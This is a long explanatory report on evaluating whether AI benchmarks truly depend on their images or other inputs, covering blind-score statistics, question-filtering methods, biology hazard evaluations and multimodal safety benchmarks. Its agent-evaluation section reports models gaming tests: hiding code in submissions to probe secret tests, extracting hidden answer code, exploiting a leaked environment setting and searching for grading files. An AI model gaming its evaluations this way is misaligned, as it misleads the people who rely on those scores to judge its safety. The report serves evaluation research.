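Only the 28 questions that the model got right because of the image, or by luck, and the 8 that went the other way affect the gap. It is (28 − 8) ÷ 100, or 20 points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of questions to another, is

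√[((28 + 8)/100 − 0.20²) ÷ 100] = √(0.32 ÷ 100) = 0.057

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 20 ± 11 points (about 9 to 31). Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give a wider interval, about 7 to 33. Pairing the scores by question narrows the interval because questions that are easy in one condition tend to be easy in the other, and this shared variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

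The retention estimate is less certain. With chance at 25%, it is 0.56, and a standard approximation for ratios gives an interval of about 0.34 to 0.77. With only 100 questions, the tester can conclude that the model keeps some of its above-chance accuracy without the images, but can't tell whether it keeps a third or three quarters. Halving the width of either interval requires about four times as many questions.

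If there are several runs, the tester first averages each question's results separately with and without the image. If the model answers a question correctly in all three runs with the image and in one of three without it, the difference for that question is 2/3. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions, which for three runs of 100 questions is still 100, not 300.

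If several questions share an image or video, they aren't independent, and this formula usually gives too narrow an interval. The tester can instead use a bootstrap, which draws images or videos at random with replacement, keeps all of each one's questions with both scores, and recalculates the gap. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Ahmed and colleagues do this with groups of rows that share a question.

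None of these intervals accounts for how results vary with the choice of prompt or replacement image. If mirage mode and guess mode give different gaps, each gap needs its own interval.

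## What should be done with items that can be answered blind?

The right response to an item that can be answered blind depends on why a model can answer it. Deleting every item that some model once answered blind is usually a mistake, because one correct blind answer is often a lucky guess and this would remove many sound items. There are four main options.

| Response | What the designer does | Main drawback |
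|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removes the item | The remaining items may be unusually hard or faulty |
| Rewrite | Changes the wording, the options or the image | It takes expert time and can introduce new clues |
| Pair | Adds a second image that gives the same question a different answer | Suitable images can be hard to find |
| Keep | Leaves the item in and publishes the blind score | Models can still gain points from the text |

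### Deleting everything a model answered blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a strict form of deletion called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison without images, in mirage mode.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any training set, and delete the questions it can answer too.
4. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

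They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks without the optional step. It removed about three quarters of each.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

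GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answering from text had inflated the original rankings. But the new leads are only 1.1 and 2.0 points, too small to mean much with about 500 questions. GPT-5.1's loss of its 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro is a more substantial change.

On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, none of the three models' scores clearly differed from the 20% expected from guessing, even with the images. This is odd because B-Clean was supposed to leave a better test of vision.

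The published figures suggest why. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 of the original questions correctly with the images, but only about 56 of these were among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept, so B-Clean deleted the other 661 or so. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 335 correctly when blind. If the figures come from consistent runs, at least 326 of the deleted questions were ones it got right with the images and wrong without them. B-Clean deleted these because another model had answered them blind. They make up at least 85% of the questions on which the images seem to have helped Gemini 3 Pro.

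Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean may not remove every flawed question, and that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. They also note that a high deletion rate doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is poor.

### How much of the deletion is luck?

If the text of a four-option question gives no help, each blind model still has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. B-Clean keeps the question only if all three models guess wrong, which has a probability of 0.75³, or 42%, so it would delete 58% of these sound questions. With five options, it would delete 49%. The problem gets worse as more models are compared, and with ten models and four options, B-Clean would delete 94%.

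The blind models did better than guessing, so some deletions were justified. The published counts roughly indicate how much the models' successes overlapped. In the table, the shared-knowledge column assumes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best blind model, could answer every question that either of the others could, and that all three guessed at the rest. The independent-successes column assumes that each model's correct answers were spread randomly across the questions. Both columns are calculated from the published counts and are not results from the paper.

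| Benchmark | Only guessing | Shared knowledge | Independent successes | Actually deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 49% | 65% | 79% | 77% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 49% | 67% | 82% | 74% |
| MMMU-Pro | 58% | 72% | 85.5% | 75% |

On MicroVQA, the three models answered 456, 468 and 335 of the 1,042 questions blind. If their successes had been independent, B-Clean would have deleted 1 − (586/1,042 × 574/1,042 × 707/1,042), or 79%, of the questions. It deleted 77%, so the models' successes overlapped little more than they would by chance. Either many questions contain weak clues that slightly improve a model's odds, or the models differ in background knowledge. In both cases, there was no clear group of bad questions for B-Clean to find, and using other models would probably have deleted a rather different set.

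MMMU-Pro shows more overlap, with 75% of questions deleted, compared with the 85.5% expected if successes were independent. This is close to the shared-knowledge case, in which about 33% of the questions are answerable from text and another 39% are deleted because of lucky guesses. In that case, more than half of the deleted questions would be sound.

A designer can greatly reduce the role of luck by asking each model several times. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 18 existing ones. They asked five models each of 23,250 questions eight times without the image, then deleted every question with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of the pool.

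If all 40 answers to a four-option question were independent guesses, the question would exceed the 50% threshold about once in 6,000 cases. But a model often repeats the same guess. If each of the five models always repeated its guess, the question would exceed the threshold whenever at least three of them guessed correctly, which happens about 10% of the time. The true rate of wrongful deletion is probably between these figures, much lower than B-Clean's 58%.

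A threshold that is too low will remove sound questions. *ExAct* (2025), a video benchmark about expert performance of physical skills, showed language models only the five answer options and removed a question if more than 20% of the models picked the right one. Since 20% is the chance score, models that are only guessing will often exceed it. With five guessing models, for example, the rule would remove 26% of sound questions.

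### Pruning compared with random removal

Iterative Bias Pruning, a method from Brown and colleagues, uses the bias scores from the Test-set Stress-Test to remove the questions with the highest scores in batches. It retrains the text-only probe after each batch because removing questions changes the answer patterns. For instance, removing many counting questions with the answer "2" may make "3" the most common answer, which a model can then exploit. The process stops when it has removed a set number of questions or when no remaining score is above a threshold.

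Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version of the VSI-Bench video benchmark. They built it with hand-written filters for each question type, not with Iterative Bias Pruning. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%), using statistics such as how close an object's size was to its category's average.

They tested the reduced version on the video model they had trained on similar questions. The model's score fell from 57.1 to 48.7 with the videos and from 44.7 to 32.0 without them, so the vision gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. The table compares this reduction with other ways of removing the same share of the questions.

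| Method | Vision gap |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 12.4 |
| Random removal, average of ten runs | 12.4 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, same share of every question type | 14.1 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, same numbers per type as the hand-written filters | 14.5 and 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random is the right control because any smaller set of questions gives a somewhat different gap by chance. The random gaps had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so an increase of 4.3 points must come from which questions the filters removed.

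Random removal doesn't rule out the possibility that the filters widened the gap by changing the mix of question types. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. When Iterative Bias Pruning removed the same share of every type, the gap still grew to 14.1 points. So at least some of the benefit of pruning comes from removing questions with text shortcuts, although the shift in question types may have contributed to the 16.7-point gap.

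The benefit also varied between models. For Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, the filters widened the gap from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For five other models, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Those models had lower blind scores before filtering, so they probably relied less on the patterns that the filters removed.

On MMMU, where the stress test had found few learnable patterns, pruning 100 questions raised one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing 100 questions at random, repeated a thousand times, gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the pruning did no better than chance.

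Even VSI-Bench-Debiased is far from free of shortcuts. The trained model's blind score is 66% of its score with the videos, compared with 78% on the original benchmark. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test on the reduced set, so it may contain new patterns.

### What filtering leaves behind

Filters can also select for the wrong things. The best evidence comes from text datasets filtered with AFLite, an algorithm introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019). AFLite uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then trains simple classifiers on many random subsets of the data. It counts how often they predict each held-out item's answer correctly, removes the most predictable items and repeats. The classifiers see the whole item, so AFLite also removes items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

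*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset that models could partly solve from the hypothesis alone.

| | Original SNLI | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa with the hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size, so the smaller training set explains only about 4 of the 30 points it lost. AFLite clearly removed many shortcuts. But human accuracy also fell by about 10 points, and people had presumably not been relying on the statistical patterns that the classifiers used. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may have removed some genuinely easy items along with the biased ones.

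Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this more directly. They filtered only the test items of four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn to do so. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before. The stronger the filter model, the less human annotators had agreed on the labels of the remaining items. These items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

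The models' ranking also depended on which one had done the filtering. A model nearly always dropped several places when the filter used the same underlying model, and it never rose. Some of this instability is noise, because small differences can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%. But noise wouldn't consistently lower the filter model's rank. A designer therefore shouldn't use a filtered benchmark to compare the model that filtered it with other models.

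Wrongly marked items are a particular problem for blind filters because a capable model will rarely choose a wrong official answer, so the item usually survives. Suppose 5% of MicroVQA's original questions (52) had a wrong official answer that no blind model ever chose. All 52 would survive B-Clean and make up 22% of the remaining 240.

Yuan and colleagues found defects in 27.8% of the 695 questions in their original pool that 12 models all got wrong. The defects included wrong official answers, ambiguous questions and scoring rules that rejected valid answers. After deleting questions that models could answer blind and questions that nearly every model could answer with the image, they had 8,831 left. AI judges and then human experts reviewed the suspicious ones and removed 1,569, about 18% of what the automatic filters had kept.

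In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue more generally against keeping only the items that a model fails. This filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the task requires, because the filter model has already mastered that skill. It can also favor models that differ from the filter model without being better. A new model could make just as many mistakes on the full set of items but score higher on the benchmark, because the filter removed items that the new model gets wrong.

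These objections apply less strongly to a blind filter, which removes only the items that a model can answer without the image. But it will still shrink topics where general knowledge is enough to answer many questions. Yuan and colleagues' full process kept 96% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, but only 15.7% of MMMU, which covers college subjects. Unusual models also still have an advantage, because a model that took no part in the filtering keeps its own blind successes while the filter models lose theirs. B-Clean avoids this by filtering with every model being compared, but adding a new model means cleaning the benchmark again and recalculating all the scores.

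The choice of filter model doesn't always matter. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces words in text questions with pictures of the same things and measures how much accuracy falls. It filtered the questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, then repeated the main filtering steps with GPT-5 mini and got the same ranking of nine models. The filter keeps a question only if the filter model can answer the complete text but fails when the key concept is missing. The first condition probably explains much of why the ranking stayed the same, because it excludes questions that are wrongly marked or too hard for the filter model. Designers of image benchmarks could also require that people or a strong model can answer each question with the image.

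Designers can also let models flag questions and leave the decision to people. For *ARCH-B* (2026), four models attempted 2,200 candidate questions with the images, and reviewers then checked the 1,013 that no more than two models had answered correctly. The designers treated the 147 questions that every model missed as possibly ambiguous or invalid, not simply as the hardest. The same approach would suit questions that models answer correctly without the images, since a reviewer can often tell whether the wording gave away the answer or the model made a lucky guess.

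### Rewriting items and adding partners

Rewriting is worth the effort when items take a long time to write. For *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), biologists spent 30 to 40 minutes writing each question and answer, and a language model then turned them into multiple-choice form. Without the images, GPT-4o scored 93% on a first version. Many of the wrong options were implausible to anyone who knew some biology, or much vaguer than the right answer. Since the fault was mainly in the options, deleting the questions would have wasted good material.

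Burgess and colleagues built an AI agent, RefineBot, to rewrite the questions without these shortcuts. When Asadi and colleagues later tested three newer models on the finished benchmark without images, the models scored between 32% and 45%. That is a large improvement on 93%, but still well above the 20% expected from guessing. According to Asadi and colleagues, the designers looked for shortcuts in guess mode, which can miss some, and this may be one reason the scores were still above chance. A designer should also test rewritten questions with models that took no part in the rewriting.

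Some clues are easy to prevent with a rule. *ExAct* requires each wrong option to be 80% to 120% as long as the right one, and within eight words of its length, so that a model can't find the answer by its length.

Removing other clues requires changing the images rather than the wording. VSI-Bench includes questions about the length of an object's longest side. Its dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can answer well without the video by giving the usual size of a dishwasher. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, so the usual size helps little. Brown and colleagues suggest choosing objects whose sizes vary more within each category, or dropping categories where sizes hardly vary.

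Pairing items, as VQA v2 and TimeBlind do, removes the benefit of a text shortcut when each pair is scored as a unit. The designer doesn't have to decide which items are flawed, and the result doesn't depend on which models helped build the benchmark. Pairing is the strongest of the four responses for new benchmarks when suitable images exist. It is much harder to apply to old benchmarks. For example, there may be no second X-ray that fits a detailed patient history and leads to a different diagnosis.

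### Keeping the items

A designer who keeps the items can still correct for them by publishing the blind score. The vision gap and retention use averages over the whole benchmark, so nobody has to judge whether a particular correct answer was lucky. On MMMU-Pro, correcting for guesses suggests that each of the three models could answer between 26% and 33% of the questions from text alone. But B-Clean removed 75% of the questions, which makes confidence intervals about twice as wide.

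Keeping the items also does little harm if the aim is to rank models that differ widely in ability. Yuan and colleagues deleted 69% of their questions, and the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.98). Models of similar ability can still change places, and scores fell by about 20% on average, so deletion matters more for claims about how well a model can see.

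When developers train on questions from the same templates, a designer should rewrite or remove the questions that are easiest to answer blind, as well as report the blind score. On the original VSI-Bench, such training raised the video model's blind score almost as much as its score with the videos. On VSI-Bench-Debiased, the same training added 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 without. Brown and colleagues released their reduced set as a separate benchmark instead of replacing the original, so older scores stay comparable and other researchers can check what the filters removed.

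## Do dangerous-capability evaluations depend on the inputs they claim to test?

The evidence is thin for tests that use images and much better for multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. Recent reports on the main virology test with images don't give scores for the same questions without the images, so we can't tell from them how much the test depends on its images. On a popular set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, three models saw only the answer options, without the questions, and picked the right answer about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

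A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cyber operations. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares four biology scores with thresholds based on expert performance. Three scores exceeded their thresholds, and OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

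These evaluations use several kinds of input besides the question.

| Test | What it covers | Input besides the question |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting laboratory experiments | Statements to choose from and, for some questions, an image |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | Reading figures from biology papers | A figure |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological hazards | Four answer options |
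| ABC-Bench | Computational biology tasks | Software tools and files |
| Cyber challenges | Finding and exploiting security flaws | A system to attack |

### Virology questions with images

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the VCT. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Accepting or rejecting each statement at random would give the right answer 6.3% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. These rates are so low that correcting for chance would make little difference to a comparison of scores with and without the images.

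Virology experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and OpenAI uses 31% as its threshold, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert. Leading models now score far above both. VCT scores also appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers that company's first open model.

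| Model | Score | Questions used | Score on the same questions without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Multimodal test | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | All 322, some with images | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | Not specified in the summary | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | All 322, some with images | Not reported |
| Beam | 52% | 107 text-only questions from a newer version | Does not apply |

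"Not reported" covers the biology sections of the two system cards, SecureBio's published results for GPT-5.5, and its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not cover Google DeepMind's system cards, the cards for newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, or the paper that introduced the VCT, any of which might include such a score. Developers may also run the check without publishing the result.

Descriptions of the test can also mislead readers. Anthropic describes it as "questions about virology that include images", whereas OpenAI writes in its card that an image "sometimes" accompanies the question. A reader of Anthropic's card could easily assume that every question behind the 57.4% score had an image.

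### Why a text-only subset is not an ablation

The newer version of the VCT has 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Reflection AI left out the image questions and gave Beam and 12 other open models the remaining 107. Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts on the same subset. Reflection AI correctly warns that the result applies only to the text-only questions.

The 107 questions never had images, so Beam's score on them is a full-input score. It doesn't show that a model can do well on the VCT without seeing the images. The score would be the same whether or not the other 172 questions needed their images, as this hypothetical example shows.

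| | 107 text-only questions | 172 image questions, with images | 172 image questions, without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images are essential | 52% | 50% | 3% |
| The text is usually enough | 52% | 50% | 48% |

Only the last column distinguishes the two cases, and filling it in would require a blind run on the 172 questions.

Comparing the text-only questions with the image questions can't replace that run either. SecureBio charts GPT-5.5's results on the full VCT and on its text-only subset, but the results could differ because the model reads images poorly or because the image questions cover harder virology, among other reasons.

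The total score on a mixed test is also a poor guide to whether a model uses the images. Suppose a model scored 52% on the text-only questions in the newer version, which would give it about 20% on the whole test. To reach 31% overall, it would need to answer only 18% of the image questions correctly, and it might do that from the text alone. If the older version has a similar mix of questions, models that score above 50% overall must be getting more of the image questions right, but they too could be doing so without using the images.

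The VCT could still be useful for judging risk even if a model had a high blind score. A model that can work out what went wrong in an experiment from the description alone has useful knowledge of virology, even if it can't interpret a laboratory photograph. But if the model succeeded by spotting which statements sounded like correct answers, the score would be weak evidence of either ability. Testing the model on the statements alone would help to tell these cases apart.

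Refusals would complicate a blind run. OpenAI counts safety refusals as correct answers to estimate the most a model might be able to do, which raises GPT-6 Astra's VCT score from 55.8% to 63.1%. If a tester applied this rule to a blind run, a model that declined to answer because the image was missing could get credit for it, and the blind score would be far too high. The adjustment can be large even in ordinary runs. It raises Astra's score on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge from 63.3% to 90.0%, past OpenAI's threshold of 80%.

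### Answering hazard questions from the options

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. They test knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not considered harmful itself. Researchers often use WMDP-Bio to check whether a safeguard has kept a model from having such knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed a reliable version of this check to find out whether their language models lacked knowledge of potentially dangerous biology. They had trained the models from scratch after removing text on the subject from the training data. First, they gave three other models the WMDP-Bio answer options without the questions.

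The models scored between 50% and 55%. Even picking the longest option every time scored 46%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the score of at least one model, Llama 3.3 70B, because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before the benchmark came out in March 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues then set aside the 405 questions (32%) that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

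| Model, given only the options | All 1,273 questions | Remaining 868 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.1% | 26.8% |

The filter brought the options-only scores fairly close to chance, partly because the same three models did the filtering.

This filter is much less likely than B-Clean to remove sound questions by luck, because all three models had to succeed rather than just one. Three models guessing independently would all be right on only 1.6% of questions, or about 20. At the scores these models got, all three would be right on about 180 questions if their successes were independent. They were actually all right on 405, so the options tended to give away the answers to a large group of questions.

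The table below shows how the models trained by O'Brien and colleagues performed when given the questions in the usual format. The strong filter removed more biology text from the last stage of training than the weak one did.

| Training data | All questions | 405 questions set aside | Remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
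| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The unfiltered model scored 52.8% with the questions, about the same as the three larger models scored without them. A reader couldn't tell from that score alone whether the model knew any hazardous biology.

Excluding the 405 questions lowered every score, but both filtered models still scored about 9 or 10 points above chance on the remaining questions. They might have kept some of the knowledge, or they might have been using weaker clues in the answer options.

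Test-taking tricks alone probably couldn't solve all 405 questions. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, and removing biology text shouldn't make a model worse at picking the longest option. Some options are complete statements about biology, so a model with the right knowledge can sometimes tell which one is true without seeing the question. Deleting all 405 questions would discard some evidence about what a model knows.

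O'Brien and colleagues also used a "cloze" version, which never shows the model the options together. It works as follows:

1. Give the model the question without any options.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length.
3. Count the question as correct if the right answer gets the highest probability.

The cloze version excludes 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which leaves 1,076. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, so much of their remaining score on the 868 multiple-choice questions probably came from comparing the options. But the cloze version is also harder, so it could miss a model's weaker knowledge.

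Another result supports the first explanation. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to try to bring out hidden knowledge, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but cloze scores did not. They suspect the alteration made the models better at general tricks for multiple-choice questions. They also ruled out a simpler explanation for the filtered models' low scores, that these models had seen too few multiple-choice questions in training. Training both the filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 100,000 extra documents of such questions raised their scores by only about 2 points.

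OpenAI removed the answer options from one of its tests, making 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols open-ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, below the 54% threshold. The 60-question test of practical knowledge still has four options per question. OpenAI and its partner never published those questions, which guards against memorised answers but not against clues in the options. The card's section on the test gives no options-only score.

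### Figures, tools and hidden files

FigQA consists of questions about figures from biology papers. Anthropic reports FigQA scores with and without tools for running code and analysing images.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.5% | 75.1% | 16.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3% | 76.7% | 17.4 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% | 9.3 points |

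Both conditions include the figure, so this comparison doesn't measure how many questions a model could answer without it, but it does provide indirect evidence that the figures matter. Tools for cropping and examining an image would help little if the models could answer from the text alone. Most of the gain therefore probably came from reading the figures better, although the models could also have used code for calculations.

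The same system card includes a reduced-input check on BrowseComp, a general test of finding obscure information online. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with its search tools and 24.0% without any tools or extended reasoning. Anthropic ran the test without tools to estimate how many answers the model had memorised. In some of the longer replies, the model had worked out the answer from what it knew, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% it got from short replies a better upper limit on memorisation. The run does not isolate the effect of web access because it also removed extended reasoning, which might have helped the model answer more questions without the web.

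An agent's test environment can contain clues that the designers didn't intend. OpenAI describes a test, now retired, in which a model received five candidate proteins and had to predict which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but this wasn't in the instructions. Some intermediate versions of GPT-6 Astra worked it out from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true".

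If the model has to identify exactly the right set of proteins, knowing that there is one binder raises the chance of a correct random guess from about 3% to 20%. This clue evidently didn't give the final model a high score, since it got 0%, but it could have taken a guesser most of the way to the 30% threshold.

Reflection AI looked for similar behaviour in two ABC-Bench tasks. Beam and another open model, Inkling 1T, searched the test environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers, but found nothing useful. On one of the tasks, GLM-5.2 hardly discussed the grading and never searched, yet passed every attempt. That task can't be passed by default, because a program checks each submitted design against four requirements and fails the attempt if the design is missing.

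The evaluation organisation METR found more serious cases when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own agent tasks (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests that would score them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These shortcuts depend on the environment, so removing the environment would not reveal them.

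Removing the environment would show which answers a model can recall or infer from the wording. For a cyber challenge, the tester could give the model the written description without the system to attack.

The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in several real systems. It solved 19 of 197 challenges in one suite, 7 of 11 longer scenarios in another, and all 22 medium and hard challenges in a third at least once. The previously unknown flaws are the strongest evidence that the model needed the systems it was attacking, because it could not have recalled flaws that nobody had published.

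An agent can also use its environment and still remember the answer. Anthropic describes a software task in which a model developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one and reproduced parts of it exactly. A run without the environment could show that a model can recall such an answer, but not whether it would have failed the original task if it had not remembered the answer.

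### What a biology benchmark can show

Even a benchmark with no shortcuts would leave much of the risk unmeasured. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the evaluations of eight AI companies. They concluded that a low benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that a high score is ambiguous.

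In June 2025, Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. The VCT targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, whereas many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the designers inserted into public protocols, but anyone misusing a model could look up the correct protocol. At the time, models had nearly reached the maximum on many such benchmarks, but not on the VCT. GPT-5.5 has since outscored every expert who took the VCT.

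Blind and options-only scores would make a high score less ambiguous by showing how much of it could come from shortcuts. They wouldn't address the other doubts Ho and Berg discuss, such as whether written answers translate into hands-on skill or whether someone with bad intentions could get access to a suitable laboratory.

A low score on image questions may also be less reassuring than it looks. A model might know the virology and fail only because it can't read the photograph. It could then still help someone who described the result in words. A text-only subset isn't an ablation, but it is useful here because it measures virology knowledge without requiring the model to read images.

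Trials with people come closer to measuring real assistance, and they can remove a different input, the AI model itself. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists wrote a virology protocol using either Mythos Preview or only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. The 12 people with the model averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than the six without it, although nobody produced a complete protocol.

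In Reflection AI's trial, ten novices used Beam and ten used another open model, Kimi K3, on a similar written task. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total, and 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros make a large benefit to a typical novice unlikely under these conditions, but the trial had no group working without a model, so it could not measure how much either model helped.

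## Do multimodal safety evaluations test image and text together?

Many multimodal safety evaluations don't test image and text together, because the text alone often reveals the danger. In four benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, automatic judges rated the text harmful by itself in nearly every harmful image-text pair. Newer benchmarks use text that doesn't reveal the danger, and most models of the time did much worse on them. But a model that refuses too readily can still score well unless the benchmark also includes harmless requests.

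A multimodal safety evaluation tests whether a model responds safely to requests that combine images and text. The relevant claim is that the model recognises a danger that appears only in the combination. For example, a user might send a photograph of a charcoal barbecue and ask, "Would this keep my bedroom warm overnight?" The photograph and the question are each harmless alone, but together they describe a carbon monoxide risk, and a safe model should warn the user.

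If the user had written "Would burning charcoal keep my bedroom warm overnight?", the model could have given the right warning without the photograph.

### When the text gives the danger away

*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this flaw visual safety information leakage. By its definition, a harmful image-text pair has the flaw if a safety judge also labels the text alone harmful. In one example, the image shows gambling and the text asks for help setting up an online gambling site.

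They tested four datasets with LlamaGuard3-Vision, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, and repeated the test with GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Harmful with the image | Harmful with the image and from the text alone | Difference | Difference with GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8% | 54.4% | 0.4 points | 5.0 points |
| JailbreakV | 65.4% | 65.0% | 0.4 points | 3.6 points |
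| HarmBench, image part | 30.9% | 30.0% | 0.9 points | 4.4 points |
| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% | 0.3 points | 0.0 points |

Ignoring the image changed LlamaGuard3-Vision's results by less than one point on every dataset. Based on the dataset sizes, that is about 7 of roughly 1,500 harmful pairs.

The judge may explain part of this result. In a separate check on items that do depend on the image, LlamaGuard3-Vision recognised only 5 of 100 unsafe responses, while GPT-4o recognised 84. A judge that can barely use images will give similar labels with and without them on any dataset. GPT-4o's results are therefore more reliable, but the text alone was still enough for at least 92% of the pairs it labelled harmful on each dataset. A good score on these benchmarks could therefore falsely reassure a developer about dangers that depend on the image.

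Training data has the same problem. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched about 80,000 safety examples for pairs in which the image and the text were each harmless on its own. Their automatic filters left only 40 pairs.

### A benchmark without the leak

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, which has 2,241 pairs, to keep the danger out of the text:

1. AI models wrote harmful requests, either about existing images or together with a description of a new image.
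2. GPT-4o reworded each request so that its text was harmless, and discarded those that were still harmful or had lost their meaning.
3. An image generator produced the new images, and another model checked that they matched their descriptions.
4. GPT-4o removed pairs that were mismatched or safe, and people reviewed the rest.

A response counts as safe if the model refuses or gives a suitable warning. GPT-4o scored 21.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 94.7%. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

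The benchmark also helps explain the odd earlier finding that safety training on text alone worked about as well as training on images and text. The table gives safety rates for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, for training on example responses and for training on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.1% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
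| Examples, images and text | 81.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Examples, text only | 95.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| Better and worse responses, images and text | 97.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% |
| Better and worse responses, text only | 90.1% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 14.0% |

On the three leaking benchmarks, both kinds of text-only training brought the safety rate above 90%. On VLSBench, text-only training reached 14.0%, well below training with images. The last two rows are the fairer comparison because the text-only version used the same data with the images removed, while the two versions trained on examples used different datasets.

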